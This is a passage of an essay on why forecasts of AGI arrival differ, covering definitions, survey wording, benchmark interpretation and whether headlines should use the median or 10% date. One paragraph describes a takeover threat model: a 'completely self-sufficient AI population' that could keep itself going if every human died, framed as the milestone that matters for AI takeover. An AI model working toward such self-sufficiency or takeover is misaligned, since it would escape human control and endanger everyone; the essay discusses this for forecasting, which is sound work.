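| AGI | 2034 | 2034 | 2034 |
| Smarter than top geniuses | 2035 | 2038 | 2044 |
| A century of technology in a year | 2036 | 2044 | 2084 |

They would look unanimous in a survey about AGI, but their answers would be 48 years apart in one about the most advanced system. Alexander's median estimate is also that ten years will pass between AI being able to do those jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before ordinary businesses finish adopting AGI. He would therefore give a later date for a target defined by its effect on employment than for one defined by genius-level ability.

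Redwood Research found a similar difference when it examined a forecast by Anthropic. In a March 2025 blog post about its recommendations to the US government, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research took this to mean AI that could fully automate AI research, most remote scientific research and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. It then compressed the schedule of *AI 2027* to fit Anthropic's date. On that timeline, AI takes over research engineering in December 2026 and powerful AI follows three and a half months later.

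Redwood thought the same step, from automated engineering to powerful AI, might take one to four years. Automating engineering might not quickly lead to automating all of AI research, and the last few skills could be hard to automate. Redwood gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance, and would have bet against it even if AI had automated all engineering by the end of 2026. Replacing "powerful AI" with "automated engineering" in a headline would therefore move Anthropic's date by a few months and Redwood's by years.

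The 6% figure dates from October 2025, and progress on one measure has since been faster than the trend behind that figure. On that trend, AI would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview did so in the spring of that year.

Different views about benchmarks can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But a forecaster might expect high scores and still give a late date, because they think high scores are weak evidence that HLMI is close. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for multi-decade timelines. Two people who differ in this way could make the same benchmark forecasts for the next two years and still be decades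 apart on AGI.

Wiblin lists four uncertainties that he thinks divide people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years:

- how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without human help,
- whether current methods can teach certain crucial abilities, such as original insight and learning from few examples,
- how far training on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, improves performance on messier work,
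- whether a shortage of computing power would limit progress even after AI had automated AI research.

The second and third of these largely determine how much the wording matters, even though none of them is about wording. If training on code also makes AI better at managing people and running experiments, the loose target and full AGI will arrive close together, so the choice of definition will matter little. If it doesn't, AI could be a superhuman programmer for years while remaining mediocre at running a small business, and forecasts could differ by years depending on which target they use.

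### The spread under identical wording

People give very different dates even when they answer exactly the same question. In Kruel's fourth instalment, five respondents gave 50% dates for the four named fields, ranging from 2020 (Richard Loosemore) to 2200 (Kevin Korb).

The range is 180 years, but only 12 without Korb. He thought AI had a 10% chance of reaching the target by 2050, while Loosemore, Anderson and Ozkural each put the chance at 90% by an earlier year.

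Five people are too few to show how much experts in general disagreed. The Oxford poll is a bit more informative. The middle half of its 50% dates ran from 2040 to 2080, which was 29 to 69 years away, so the longer wait was about 2.4 times the shorter one.

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the definition affected forecasts about as much as who was answering. Asking about "every occupation" instead of "every task" multiplied the predicted wait by 2.7. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years, a wait 2.5 times as long. Both regional figures are averages, so the differences between individuals must have been larger.

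General optimism about machines doesn't seem to explain the regional difference. Both groups expected automated truck driving in a little over ten years, but the Asian group expected automated retail sales in 10 years and the North American group in about 20. Seniority and citation counts didn't predict when respondents expected HLMI.

The survey also included two questions about why people disagree over AI timelines and AI safety, but the article's main text doesn't report the answers or explain the regional gap. The article therefore shows that researchers disagreed under a single definition, but not why they did.

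Even when people answer identically worded questions, some of the spread in their answers may come from interpreting the words differently. Anderson told Kruel she assumed he was asking whether machines could turn a messy situation into a solvable model by themselves. Orseau explained his dates in terms of AI reaching human level "in most domains", which is broader than four fields. The Oxford poll's definition relied on the phrase "virtually all cognitive tasks". A New Year 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, singles out "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" as phrases that people interpret in massively different ways. TED-AI's definition contains both phrases.

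A precise definition wouldn't end the disagreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same model and share a definition of the automated coder, but in April their medians were two years apart. For TED-AI the difference was probably three or four years, since Lifland had moved his median about 1.5 years earlier, to roughly mid-2033.

A simple formula in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how this can happen. It takes the factor by which AI currently speeds up software engineers at AI companies and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate until the factor reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a factor of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a factor of 20 for the automated coder. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026 to May 2028.

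Changing only the estimate of today's speedup to 4, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for themselves in an April survey, would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A factor of 1.04, the low end of a METR study and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, would push the date back to spring 2030. The target, condition and formula are the same in all three cases, so a disagreement about how useful AI is to programmers today is enough to move the date by two and a half years.

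### The same year for different things

Forecasters can also name the same year and disagree. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028, and in July Metaculus forecasters gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI". Kokotajlo's target is the automation of software engineering, while the Metaculus target is a set of tests such as school mathematics and a video game. Their forecasts for something closer to full AGI differ. Kokotajlo expected TED-AI by about 2030, but Metaculus forecasters expected to wait until October 2032 for the harder of their two targets, even though it is easier than TED-AI in most respects.

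A single year can also stand for different probabilities. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Alexander recalls saying at the time that there was only about a 20% chance of things going that fast. The year in the title therefore stood for roughly a 50% chance to Kokotajlo and a 20% chance to Alexander. Alexander could also truthfully give two different years for when he expects AGI, because his median is 2034 but the scenario he considers most likely has it arriving in 2031.

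Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI also varied in its wording. The blog post about its recommendations said "we expect" powerful AI by early 2027. The recommendations said it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The Dario Amodei essay that the post cited said it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Redwood Research thought some of these statements suggested a probability above 50% and others one above about 25%, and used roughly 50% in its analysis. Someone who gave powerful AI a 25% chance by early 2027 could have agreed with the recommendations and disagreed with the blog post.

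The post in Planned Obsolescence argues that forecasters should choose a milestone that suits their purpose and describe it by its consequences. Its author wants to know whether AI could take over the world, and so proposes forecasting "a completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, together with chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This milestone is directly connected to the danger of takeover because AI that killed everyone before reaching it would soon shut down too.

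The author thinks such a population might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. The author expects many people who say that AGI already exists to find this forecast crazy. One commentator had recently called Claude Opus 4.5 basically AGI. The author disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine, but thought a different dispute was more interesting. Two people who both say AGI arrived in 2025 may have completely different expectations for 2036, and asking them about self-sufficient AI would reveal the difference.

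The drawback of the new target is that it depends on deployment as well as ability. People might keep running power stations themselves even when AI could do it. The author considers this an advantage, and expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can. If someone doubts that, the disagreement is real and worth finding. But a late date could then reflect either slow technology or slow adoption, and forecasters would have to be asked separately which they expect. Kruel's target avoids this problem because it depends only on what AI can do, though it is much less informative about what would happen next.

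### Whether the headline should be the 10% date

Most people who quote a forecast quote the median. *AI Risk timelines* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes using the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and making it the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence. The post argues that waiting until the odds are even is reckless if the whole world is at stake. It uses an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people would already be preparing if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year. Based on a combined forecast from Metaculus and two prediction markets, the post puts the 10% date at 2026.

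The argument against using a median as the deadline for preventing a disaster is correct, but it doesn't establish 10% as the right threshold. Suppose that preparing causes a loss of *c* and being caught unprepared causes a loss of *L*. Preparation is worthwhile once the probability of needing it exceeds *c*/*L*. The median is therefore the right deadline only if *L* is twice *c*, and the 10% date only if *L* is ten times *c*. For human extinction the ratio would be far higher, so the same reasoning would lead to a 1% date or an even earlier one. Any such deadline must also allow time to negotiate the treaty.

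The main objection in the comments was that the forecast relies partly on Metaculus questions that are lists of tests. A commenter argued that a company could train one network on those tests without making it good at anything else, let alone dangerous. The post's author replied that Metaculus requires a single unified system, and the commenter answered that one network trained on several separate tasks meets that requirement. The author accepted the point but noted that nobody seemed to be doing this, and agreed that the most relevant ability for extinction risk would be AI research at the level of top company staff. The commenter said forecasters should then ask about that ability directly. The date by which AI has a 10% chance of passing the Metaculus tests is probably earlier than the date by which it has a 10% chance of automating AI research.

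Others rejected the number itself. One commenter thought the chance of AGI this year was below 10%, and another thought it was far less than 1 in 10,000 even by the end of 2035. The date by which the second commenter would give AGI a 10% chance may be decades away, and changing the headline percentile wouldn't reduce the disagreement.

A better argument for the 10% date is that it depends less on the wording. Allowing for a moderate risk of catastrophe hardly changes it, and in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, switching from tasks to occupations moved it far less than it moved the median. But forecasts that agree about the next few years can still differ greatly about the decades after them, and a headline that gives only the 10% date hides that difference. Even if the forecasts were good, the date would also pass without human-level AI nine times out of ten, and readers who remembered only the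 headline would think the forecasters had been wrong.

Publishing more of the distribution avoids having to choose. According to one commenter, Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that our probabilities should cover a wide range of dates and that our decisions should reflect this. Even full distributions should be compared with care. The same commenter says they usually state probabilities close to their own view, before deferring to other people, and that deferring makes their distribution wider and its median later.

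For a particular decision, it's often simplest to start from a year instead of a percentile. Someone considering a ten-year research programme needs the probability that AI will reach the target within ten years. This choice can also affect the forecast, since AI Impacts respondents who were asked about fixed years implied later arrival than those asked about fixed probabilities.
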